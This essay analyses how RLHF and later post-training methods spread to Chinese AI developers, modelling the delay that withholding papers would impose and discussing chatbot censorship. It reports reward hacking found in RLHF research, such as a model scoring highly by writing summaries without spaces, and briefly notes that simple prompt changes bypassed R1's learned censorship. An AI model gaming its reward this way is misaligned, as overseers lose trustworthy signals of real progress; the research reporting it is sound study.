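MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone starting again would partly have to reinvent them. The Manhattan Project's physicists had badly underestimated this kind of knowledge. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The work ended up needing several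 thousand staff.

According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, the Soviet Union had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to build its bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. The article also describes the new Livermore laboratory in the United States, which had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed, and one of them didn't knock over the tower that held the device.

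Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry and Livermore was deliberately trying new designs. Dennis concludes only that a programme without the right experience will probably still succeed, but later, at greater cost and with more early failures.

Western laboratories have also lacked know-how that foreign groups had. Russian physicists measured a property of sapphire crystals about twenty years before Western groups managed to repeat the measurement in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

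Language models are easier to copy than lasers in one respect, because a program runs the same way in Shanghai as in San Francisco, apart from hardware differences. The program also includes the equivalent of the metal frame, even if its author didn't think to mention it. Dennis points out that tacit skill can also be built into standard equipment. When biologists first copied DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now they buy a machine. Machine learning methods can become standard tools within months, when somebody adds a working version to a free software library.

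### What the RLHF papers left out

Sixteen months after InstructGPT became public, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) described stable RLHF training as still a puzzle. The team, from Fudan University in Shanghai and ByteDance, thought the cost of trial and error was discouraging researchers and set out to find why PPO training so often failed.

Zheng and colleagues' first runs looked healthy on the usual charts. The training loss settled and the reward model's scores kept rising, but human judges and GPT-4 did not rate the answers any higher. The model had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly, and its answers were becoming longer and more predictable. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the reward was a poor guide to progress, and they learned to watch the length and predictability of the answers and how far the model had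 moved from its starting point.

The reward model also surprised them. It was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after 1,000, but PPO gave poor results when they started from the 200-step version. A team that stopped early to save money could not have predicted this from the accuracy figure.

They then tried many of the fixes that researchers had suggested for PPO in other settings.

| Change to PPO training | What happened |
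|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their recent spread | No real improvement |
| Normalising rewards and cutting off extreme values | More stable, but longer training could still end in collapse |
| KL penalty for moving away from the starting model | Stable over long runs |
| Training the value network before starting PPO | More stable |
| Skipping SFT | Failed, with severe damage to the model's language |

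OpenAI's papers included the KL penalty, but readers could not easily tell how much it mattered. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect, while the Fudan team used 0.05 and found the penalty critical. If training makes a stock refusal a hundred times more likely, the penalty is 0.005 points of reward at Anthropic's setting and 0.23 at Fudan's. A reader who used Anthropic's setting on a smaller model could have seen training collapse without knowing why.

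The combined recipe worked well. On harmful English prompts, annotators preferred the RLHF model's answers 62 percent of the time and the SFT model's 5 percent, and rated the rest as ties. The RLHF model lost to ChatGPT on 24 percent of these prompts, down from 45 percent. Zheng and colleagues list political sensitivity among the subjects it handled better.

If a university-led team counts as a Chinese developer, one of the adoption lags is also shorter. This paper describes a full RLHF pipeline in July 2023, the same month as Meta's report and two months before Baichuan's and Alibaba's. The lag from InstructGPT to a documented Chinese pipeline is then sixteen months, with no extra lag behind Meta.

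Some of the team's know-how didn't last. The team called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) indispensable, which may have been true for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. Eighteen months later, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT, using a far larger model and problems whose answers a program could check.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tried more literally to fill in what OpenAI had left out. The five researchers, from Hugging Face, the Mila institute in Montreal and the Chinese games company NetEase, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work from scratch and listed more than twenty details that a newcomer would need. They describe the result as the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's method improves with model size. It came three and a half years after the original paper.

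Many of the details are as mundane as the wire in Collins's laser. The reward model learns to score an answer only at a special marker that shows where the answer ends. If the language model runs out of space before writing the marker, the score is meaningless. Huang and colleagues give every such answer a score of −1 and suspect OpenAI did the same. Programmers often use the same marker as padding to make texts equal in length. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end marker, and the model never learns to write it and stop.

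Another detail is whether to use dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. The ratio that PPO uses for clipping should be exactly 1 before the first update, but dropout makes it wrong from the start. OpenAI's researchers had turned dropout off, and Huang and colleagues did the same.

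Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's released code to fill some of the paper's gaps and correct some of its errors, including what they call a minor typo in the formula for the reward model's starting weights. But they still had to guess at other details. OpenAI trained on a million summaries but had only 116,722 posts in the training set, so they made an "educated guess" that it had gone through the posts several times.

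Even with all these details in place, in two runs a 1-billion-parameter model still earned high rewards by writing its summaries without spaces between words. GPT-3.5 picked those summaries over human ones less than 20 percent of the time. The best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, won nearly 80 percent of its comparisons.

Hardly any of this know-how is tacit in the strong sense of knowledge that people can't put into words. OpenAI's researchers could have written most of it down, and once others did, any competent programmer could use it. Judgment about what to try next and when to give up is harder to write down.

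A team also has to debug the method whether or not it has the paper. Suppose it needs one month to learn the method from the paper, or three months to guess it without the paper, and then four months to get it to work. Withholding the paper lengthens the project from five months to seven, a delay of only two months. Having to work out unwritten know-how can therefore slow a newcomer without adding much to the time the paper saves.

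### Code and open models

OpenAI's 2019 release gave outsiders a complete working example of preference training on GPT-2. Huang and colleagues took from that code a step that rescales the rewards in each batch. Hugging Face's library TRL later made RLHF, and then DPO, available to people who had never read OpenAI's code. In April 2023 Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, which packaged all three stages of the InstructGPT recipe. Zheng and colleagues still complained about the lack of open implementations that July, so evidently people could run the code without knowing how to get good results from it. But they too relied on a Microsoft technique, which saves memory by dividing the gradients and optimiser state among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each.

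Zheng and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA for their English model and from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version trained further on Chinese text, for their Chinese model. They used 160,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons for the English reward model and hired annotators to make 39,000 Chinese ones. A university group could therefore study RLHF without paying to train a base model, and could compare its results with those of others who had started from the same model.

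An open base model lets more people work out how to do post-training for themselves, although it can't replace a paper on the subject because it contains no instructions. Before LLaMA, a Chinese university that wanted to experiment on a good model mostly needed a company's help.

Chinese developers now supply open models and training code, and also make extensive use of American open models. DAPO's training code is built on verl, ByteDance's open-source framework, and Zhipu has built its own system, slime, to speed up the reinforcement learning of its GLM models. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's open models have largely taken over LLaMA's old role. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates.

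Jin and colleagues also counted forks, the copies of a public code repository that programmers make to work on. Around major American policy changes such as new chip controls, weekly forks by Chinese developers rose by 0.143 per language-model repository, compared with 0.012 for American developers. The timing fits the idea that restrictions push Chinese developers towards tools nobody can take away, although other events in the same weeks could also explain the rise. If American labs and companies stopped releasing code tomorrow, Chinese developers would lose future improvements but would still have a full set of tools for post-training.

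### People who change jobs

Collins traced twelve main transfers of knowledge between laser laboratories, four of which involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. RLHF spread among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in much the same way. If Chinese developers had depended on the same channel, their teams would probably include many people who had worked in American labs.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found past affiliations for 201 of them.

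| Career history | Researchers | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 | 24% |
| – for one year | 31 | 15% |
| – for two to four years | 9 | 4% |
| – for five years or more | 9 | 4% |

The Hoover Institution repeated the exercise in June 2026 with seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had only been at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before. The 80 with American experience were the most cited group, and only 10 of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers were known to have spent their whole careers in China. People with foreign experience may therefore have been disproportionately important.

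The figures also cover people in very different jobs. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. There is little reason to expect that someone who wrote example answers in Hangzhou would have worked in California.

Some of the career histories are doubtful too. Some DeepSeek authors supposedly now work in the United States at Boston Children's Hospital or the drug company Otsuka. Zegart and Johnston list Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but he is known to have studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. The catalogue has probably merged the records of some people who share a name. Such mistakes would mostly add foreign experience that researchers never had, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 55 percent.

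Even so, the finding counts against the idea that DeepSeek's success came mainly from people trained in American labs. The 49 researchers with American experience had been at 65 institutions in 26 states, and no institution had hosted more than three of them. Few of those institutions can have been training large models on human preferences, so a year at an American university probably would not have taught a researcher OpenAI's unwritten rules for running PPO.

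The finding is much weaker evidence on whether DeepSeek could have managed without Western research. Someone who has never left China can read every paper OpenAI publishes and run the code the same day. DeepSeek's researchers cite InstructGPT and built GRPO from PPO, regardless of where they studied. Home-grown staff show that China can train people who use this research very well, which most sceptics already accept.

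One well-placed person can also matter more than many who spent a year abroad. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, may remember which experiments failed and which results surprised people, even if he took no documents. Papers seldom include such details. Researchers in China told Lambert on his 2026 visit that moving between labs is normal (Interconnects), so this knowledge can then spread within the country. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any one move has helped.

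Foreign companies have also trained researchers inside China. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. According to MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), the lab's former staff included Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and the founders of several start-ups. In 2015 four of the lab's researchers published the ResNet paper, which showed how to train much deeper neural networks and became the most cited AI paper of the following years. All four had studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none seems to have worked outside China before then.

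ResNet is good evidence that Chinese-trained researchers can produce important new ideas, since four of them developed it. But they did so in a laboratory that an American company funded and ran, so it doesn't show that they would have developed it without American involvement. Because the laboratory is in Beijing, a career database could easily list someone who moved from there to DeepSeek as never having left Chinese institutions.

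Matt Sheehan, an analyst at MacroPolo, thought China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never founded the laboratory. The effect of a forced closure in 2012 would have been less clear, because the researchers might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and published ResNet there, or gone to the deep learning institute that Baidu set up in 2013. These are one analyst's judgments, but they suggest that timing matters a great deal, since by 2012 the laboratory had already trained many of the people who would build the industry.

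### Model outputs and bought data

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to an American congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from, and that employees had written programs to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models for training (Arámburo, Dey and Seetharaman, 2026, *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*). DeepSeek did not immediately respond. Anthropic made similar accusations against Chinese developers that month.

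Both companies compete with the developers they accuse and want Washington to protect them, but the accusations are plausible. Distillation is cheap and effective, as the Shanghai group had shown with o1. If DeepSeek did go to such trouble, it must have thought the outputs were worth having, but that doesn't show how much it would lose without them.

A Chinese developer without access to other models' answers would probably lose less than the accusations of copying imply. Developers mainly use those answers to get their own model to a reasonable level before reinforcement learning. After that, the model learns from rewards on its own attempts, and another model's answers are much less useful. The difficult work is writing varied tasks, building checks that the model can't cheat and keeping the training stable, and a developer can't copy any of that from a rival's answers.

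The starting data can still save a lot of computing. Suppose a model solves 1 in 50 of the problems in a training set, and fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raises that to 1 in 5. The model then needs an average of 5 attempts for each correct answer instead of 50. Without the stronger model, the developer could have its own model make the 50 attempts, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on those and repeat. That is slower and more expensive, but it needs no new idea. The developer could also pay experts to write solutions, as American labs do, and China has plenty of mathematicians and engineers to hire. R1-Zero is the best evidence that a model can learn to reason without example reasoning, although its base model's training data included some OpenAI outputs from the web.

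This argument is weaker for refusals and general helpfulness, where a program can't check the answer. There, a stronger model can grade answers as well as provide examples. But an American model is poorly suited to a developer that must meet China's content rules. If asked to comment on VPNs, it would probably explain why people use them, and a model trained on such answers would learn to be equally frank. The developer would then have to train that frankness out with its own examples and labels.

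Know-how may also travel through data companies. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an unconfirmed story from people in the industry in Beijing. In the story, an American lab pays about $10 million for expert-labelled data and gets one or two months of exclusive use, after which Chinese labs buy part of the same data for $1 million or $2 million. Researchers at Chinese labs, however, told Lambert during his visit that the data on sale to them was poor and that it was often better to make their own, and some spent much of their time building tasks for reinforcement learning. Both accounts could be true of different labs, but Lambert's doesn't suggest that Chinese developers depend on bought data.

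### Which channels best replace a missing paper

For a team that already has a good base model and some experience of training, the channels rank roughly as follows.

| Rank | Channel | What the team gets | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working code, with settings and data | The method itself, including details the paper would have missed | Why it works, and new settings for a different model |
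| 2 | Someone who has used the method | The main idea, the mistakes to avoid and help when training fails | The code and the data |
| 3 | Outputs of a model trained with it | A clear target and some starting data | The method |
| 4 | Open base models | Something to experiment on | The method and the target |
| 5 | Bought data | Examples or labels for particular tasks | Nearly everything else |

Code can be a better guide to a method than the paper, as the corrected typo shows. But a lab that withholds a paper to keep its method secret is unlikely to publish the code, so others usually have to write their own. Programmers in many countries did this for RLHF, and their versions are now too widely available for any company to withdraw.

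People come second because they can help with unexpected problems. But they are much scarcer than code, and they help only the lab that hires them, at least at first. Judging by OpenAI's early history, pay and contracts don't keep staff at a company for long.

Model outputs reach far more rivals than any one researcher could, because anyone with access to the product can collect them. The developer can block accounts and hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, but it can't sell answers to the public and keep them from every competitor. However, competitors can learn almost nothing about methods like DPO from the outputs.

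The ranking would change for a team starting from nothing. Such a team would need an open base model most, because without one it could not use the code or test what a new colleague remembered. Large Chinese developers were past that stage by 2023, and they can now get most of the tools they need from each other.

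## How much delay withholding papers would impose

A Western lab that withholds a paper can now delay only methods that are still new. A few people have estimated similar delays, but for other developers and other purposes.

### What the published estimates measure

The most detailed estimate comes from Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. It traces how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread to other developers, covering nine models and drawing on exchanges with about 30 experts. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months to discover one or the other, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

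Cottier started by asking when people in the field would have expected a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3. The average growth in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. But leading models often use about ten times more compute than the average, and allowing for that gave July 2020, a wait of only two months. A researcher who had trained large models also told Cottier that GPT-3 probably pushed other labs forward by about a year. Cottier gave these three figures weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

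0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Swapping the first two weights would have given 15.5 months, so the estimate depends heavily on them. Cottier then used judgment to cut the original estimate to six months, mainly because a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3's scale surprising and because interest in large pretrained models had been growing since 2018.

The result is really an estimate of how much other labs gained from knowing that GPT-3 existed. Cottier could not separate the paper's effect from the effects of inside knowledge and the excitement afterwards, and ranked publicity first among the factors that sped up rivals. Google searches for GPT-3 hardly rose in the six weeks after the paper, then climbed sharply in July 2020, when early users began posting examples of what the model could do. Withholding the paper but releasing the model might therefore have delayed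 rivals by much less than six months.

Compute was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3. Cottier estimated that a typical project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. The first successful attempt at a copy, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, which gave the architecture and training settings. DeepMind, which was not trying to make a copy, had a better model within seven months. So a published method can go unused for two years if few developers can afford it or want an exact copy. Post-training costs far less, so a missing idea could account for more of the delay than it did with GPT-3.

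Christiano and Habryka were instead estimating how much sooner the world would get very powerful AI. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days. Habryka thought ChatGPT's release had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, out of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, or 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that estimate, and thought powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

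Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building general AI, and so count for three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment. There was also some chance that ChatGPT's release had dramatically changed the race between Google and Microsoft.

| Estimate by | What did not happen | What comes later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
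| Cottier | Publication of the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers | Another developer's discovery of either | 6 months (1 to 18) |
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | Powerful AI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | Powerful AI | 8 to 16 weeks |

None of these estimates is about China or about withholding a post-training paper. In Cottier's study, the other developer could be anyone, and was most likely Google or DeepMind. The figures from Christiano and Habryka are small partly because so many things affect the pace of AI. Chinese labs could get RLHF a year late without delaying powerful AI by more than a few days. Cottier also warns that many of the study's conclusions rest on intuition, and that its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of ten.

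### A model of the wait

In a simple model, a developer without the paper must wait for the idea, then needs as long to get the method working as a developer with the paper. The delay is therefore the wait for the idea, and an estimate for China would depend on how long that wait would be.

The idea can arrive by several routes. If each has a constant chance per month of delivering it, the average wait is

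average delay = 1 / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

Here p₁ is the monthly chance that someone works the method out from a public product, p₂ is the monthly chance that it arrives through code or a new colleague, and p₃ is the monthly chance that the developer discovers it alone. Suppose p₁ is 0.15, p₂ is 0.05 and p₃ is 0.03.

| Routes still open | Sum of rates | Average delay | Range covering 90 percent of outcomes |
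|---|---|---|---|
| Product, people and code, own discovery | 0.23 | 4.3 months | 1 week to 13 months |
| People and code, own discovery | 0.08 | 12.5 months | 3 weeks to 3 years |
| Own discovery | 0.03 | 33 months | 2 months to 8 years |

The top row corresponds to counterfactual A, in which the lab withholds the paper but sells the product. The bottom row is close to C. The ranges are wide because discovery is random in this model, so even someone who knew the exact rates could not predict a particular delay well.

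A rate of 0.15 would mean an average wait of 6.7 months if developers could learn the method only from the product. DeepSeek was quicker with o1, taking a little over four months to work out a method and build the model. But OpenAI had said that o1 used reinforcement learning, and rivals could easily check their own progress on mathematics problems. For a method like DPO, which users can't detect in a chatbot's answers, p₁ is close to zero.

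The rate of 0.05 for people and code means one arrival every 20 months. OpenAI staff took RLHF to other labs at roughly that pace, first to DeepMind in October 2019 and then to Anthropic in 2021. Chinese labs had no such recruits at the time, so the rate is probably too high for 2020. The rate is more plausible today because people like Yao have moved from OpenAI to Chinese companies.

The best guide to the pace of independent discovery is public-key cryptography, where outsiders took between just under three years and nearly seven to find what GCHQ had discovered and kept secret. Those gaps imply discovery rates of about 0.03 to 0.012 per month. The model uses 0.03, which is generous to independent inventors. At 0.012, a developer who could get a method only by discovering it would wait nearly seven years on average.

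Changing one rate at a time shows which of them matters most while the product is public.

| Rate changed | Average delay if halved | Average delay if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Working it out from the product (0.15) | 6.5 months | 2.6 months |
| People and code (0.05) | 4.9 months | 3.6 months |
| Own discovery (0.03) | 4.7 months | 3.8 months |

The delay from withholding a paper depends mainly on whether the product stays on sale. If it does, assuming that Chinese labs could never have invented the method themselves raises the delay only from 4.3 months to 5, so two people who disagree completely about Chinese inventiveness should still give nearly the same answer. Their disagreement matters more if the lab hides the product too, because the same assumption then raises the average delay from 12.5 months to 20.

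In counterfactual B, if the company withholds the paper and also hides the product for a year, the average delay is 9.4 months, about five months longer than if it withholds only the paper.

These figures assume that nobody else publishes the method. Other groups often do, and in the spring of 2023 four of them published ways to train on ranked answers within about two months. Adding outside publication as a fourth route, with a monthly chance of 0.5, cuts the delay from 4.3 months to 1.4. A single lab that withholds a paper in a crowded field should expect a delay of about 1.4 months. A delay of 4.3 months would require its competitors and the universities to withhold the method too.

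Uncertainty about the rates, by contrast, raises the expected delay. If p₁ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, its average is 0.15, but the corresponding delays are 7.7 months and 3 months, which average 5.4. The model also leaves out any building time that a paper saves. InstructGPT's practical advice would have spared a team some failed runs, so W alone is slightly shorter than the full delay from going without the paper.

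### Why R1 came sooner than RLHF

DeepSeek published R1 about four months after o1-preview, with no recipe to follow. Baichuan and Alibaba documented RLHF about ten months after ChatGPT, although OpenAI had published the recipe before ChatGPT came out. These cases seem to show the opposite of this model, in which a developer with the paper finishes sooner than the same developer would without it.

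This is consistent with the model if building time, T, fell sharply. The idea of RLHF was already public, so W was zero and T was about ten months from ChatGPT's release. For R1, W and T together came to a little over four months. Even if DeepSeek guessed the right method on the first day, making W zero, T was less than half as long as it had been for RLHF.

Chinese developers were more capable by then. When ChatGPT appeared, few Chinese companies had a strong base model, trained annotators and working code for reinforcement learning on language models. By September 2024, DeepSeek had been using GRPO for at least seven months and was about to finish DeepSeek-V3, so it could start testing ideas about o1 almost immediately.

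But money and chips can explain only part of the delay. Meta had plenty of both in 2023 and still took eight months after ChatGPT to document its pipeline, only two months less than the Chinese companies. Nearly everyone outside OpenAI's circle lacked experience with this kind of training. By late 2024 many more teams had it, partly because others had since published papers and code. Those publications therefore helped DeepSeek manage without OpenAI's recipe for o1.

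The tasks also differed, since a program could check R1-Zero's answers, whereas Baichuan had to collect human judgments. That would have made R1 quicker to build even for an equally capable team. DeepSeek was also the fastest of several teams to publish a strong reasoning model, and the slower ones may have needed much longer. These explanations overlap, and the dates alone aren't enough to determine how much of the six-month difference each accounts for.

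If capacity was a large part of it, withholding a paper probably causes a shorter delay now than it did in 2019. A lab with good tools can test more guesses in a month, so it is more likely to find the right one. Suppose p₁ was 0.05 when few Chinese teams could run such experiments and has since tripled to 0.15. With the other rates unchanged, the average delay would have fallen from 7.7 months to 4.3.

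### Methods that labs could still withhold

Labs can no longer withhold RLHF, DPO or the rest of the older stack, but they can still choose whether to publish their next alignment methods and the remaining details of how they train models to follow written rules.

Demand in China may limit adoption of methods like these more than access does. That could explain DeepSeek's two-year lag in adopting AI feedback. If a company has no use for a method until two years after its invention, secrecy does not delay it during those years, and it may get the method anyway through people or code. With p₂ at 0.05, the chance of that happening within 24 months is 70 percent. In the other 30 percent of cases, the company starts looking when it wants the method and waits 4.3 months on average, so the expected delay falls to about 1.3 months.

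EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But most of the research groups are at universities, and companies may not use their methods in products. The gap between research and products can be wide, as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's evaluation.

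Political content is different because the state demands that companies control it. A new method that did this better than existing ones could spread quickly, even if companies ignored its other uses.

### What a delay would buy

The value of a few months' delay depends on how well censors can manage with existing tools. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, models that pass the state's registration process are probably controlled in two ways, by fine-tuning towards approved values and by a filter for sensitive words. Neither requires anything as elaborate as RLHF. Ball and Hackemann rate controls on a running model, such as filters and hidden instructions, as cheap and easy to change but superficial. They consider post-training more demanding and more lasting, although users can still get round it.

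ChatYuan, which a Hangzhou company launched on 3 February 2023, was one of the first Chinese chatbots in the style of ChatGPT. Its crude filter missed some politically sensitive answers. According to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023), the chatbot had a long list of banned terms, and a question about Xi Jinping produced only a message that the entry broke the rules. But its answer to a question about the economy listed problems, including weak growth and a property bubble, and described the outlook as not optimistic. Taiwan News reported another answer that called Russia's actions in Ukraine a war of aggression.

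The company suspended the service within six days of its launch, or within three according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Its notice cited a violation of regulations without specifying which answers were responsible, and a later notice cited maintenance. If the viral answers were the reason, as many users assumed, the filter failed because it looked for forbidden words in the question, and a question about the economy may not contain any.

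The company released a new version six weeks later. ClueAI's *ChatYuan-large-v2* (2023), the model's page on Hugging Face, dates the first upload to 23 March. Alibaba Cloud's *快速使用*, a quick-start guide to the model, says the new version had learned to refuse some dangerous and harmful questions. The guide mentions improvements to the fine-tuning data and to RLHF, among other things, but doesn't say which of them produced the refusals or whether the refusals covered politics. Still, a small company apparently added trained refusals within weeks. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals could have been enough, and no Western lab could have prevented that by withholding a paper.

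ChatYuan's withdrawal also suggests that if the tools for control had come later, Chinese users would probably have had no chatbot, or one with a much heavier filter. The company took ChatYuan down when it could not control it well enough. A delay would have held back Chinese AI products, which some people in Washington might welcome, but it would not have given Chinese users a frank chatbot. This is a single case from before the state issued its rules for chatbots, and other companies might have taken more risks.

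Those rules have since made blunt filtering harder. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024 on how officials test models. Developers have to remove problematic material from the training data and keep a list of sensitive keywords, which they are supposed to update weekly. But under standards issued in February 2024, a model should not decline more than 5 percent of the test questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 80 of them contain a listed name. A filter that blocks all 80 would exceed the limit of 50, so the model has to answer at least 30 of them acceptably.

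An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice, guessed and adjusted, and passed on the second attempt, but this took months. The Western papers on RLHF and DPO were all public by then. Better methods for teaching a model fine distinctions might have shortened the work.

DeepSeek's chatbot seems to suppress information mostly through what the model has learned. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports an audit in which only 12 of 646 sensitive topics produced an error message or an empty reply. Much of the suppression was in the wording of the answers, which often left out things that had appeared in the model's reasoning, and a keyword filter can't rewrite answers that way.

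The learned censorship is not very robust. *R1dacted* (2025) describes more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored, and a simple change to the prompt got round most of the censorship. When developers trained smaller models on R1's outputs, the censorship carried over only in part. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reports a similar weakness across several models, where those that refused most often were not the hardest to trick. The Chinese models could distinguish ordinary political criticism from organised protest, but they also refused some criticism that posed little risk of leading to protest.

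A censor may not need to fix these faults. The same paper cites earlier research on the Chinese internet, which found that censorship works partly by making information troublesome to find. This deters most people, even if a determined user can still get it. By that standard R1 may already be good enough, and the government has let DeepSeek keep operating.

SFT and filters probably meet the basic needs of censorship, and Chinese developers also have preference training and GRPO. A new Western method could produce refusals that withstand jailbreaks, or a model that follows complicated political guidelines without refusing harmless questions. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment to achieve both for its own safety rules. If withholding papers would hinder censorship at all, it would be with methods like this, and censored chatbots would stay easier to trick and clumsier than they might have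 been for some months.

### Who else would wait

Secrecy delays everyone outside the lab, and the groups with the fewest resources would probably wait longest. Cottier estimated that the lack of published training code delayed Meta's attempt to copy GPT-3 by about two weeks, and delayed the attempt by EleutherAI, a collective made up largely of part-time volunteers, by about two months. Alibaba and DeepSeek have resources like Meta's, while many university researchers who study AI safety have resources closer to EleutherAI's.

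Suppose that withholding a paper delays Chinese companies by four months and outside safety researchers by four times as long. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if a month of censors using the method does at least four times as much harm as a month of outside safety research does good. The ratio is only illustrative, and it may overstate the loss to safety research, because much of that research takes place inside the large labs. The lab that invented the method would lose nothing, and other labs might have something similar.

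The lab could reduce the harm to outside research by sharing the paper privately with trusted universities and other companies, but any reader might change jobs or talk. If wider sharing doubled the rate for people and code to 0.10, the average delay for Chinese developers would fall from 4.3 months to 3.6. Losing 0.7 months of delay seems a small sacrifice for letting outside researchers work on the method, though this assumes that the lab can judge who is trustworthy and that those left out have little to contribute.

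Later safety work also builds on earlier methods. Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that researchers struggle to make progress on hard alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions. Many of the more ambitious proposals also need a reward learned from human judgments. If OpenAI had withheld the papers of 2017 to 2020, academics would have found it harder to discover how models exploit a reward model, which the Fudan team and others later documented publicly.

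Delaying publication is a milder option that labs have already used. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. In both cases the lab also kept the model itself quiet, so these delays are evidence about hiding a product and its paper together. Delaying only the paper on a chatbot that a lab already sells should have a smaller effect.

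Outside scrutiny would suffer if Chinese developers became more secretive too. Researchers abroad can download many Chinese models and check how training has changed them. China has proposed export controls on AI, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of these models, though it isn't doing so now. Beijing has its own reasons for considering this and may not care what Western labs publish. But if Western secrecy made Chinese closure more likely, researchers would lose access to the models they most need to audit, as well as to methods like GRPO that Western developers now use.

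Ball and Hackemann propose other remedies, including more competition between models, better audits and public education about how developers shape a model's answers. Audits in particular depend on openness, because an auditor who knows how a developer trained a model has a much better idea of where to look for censorship.
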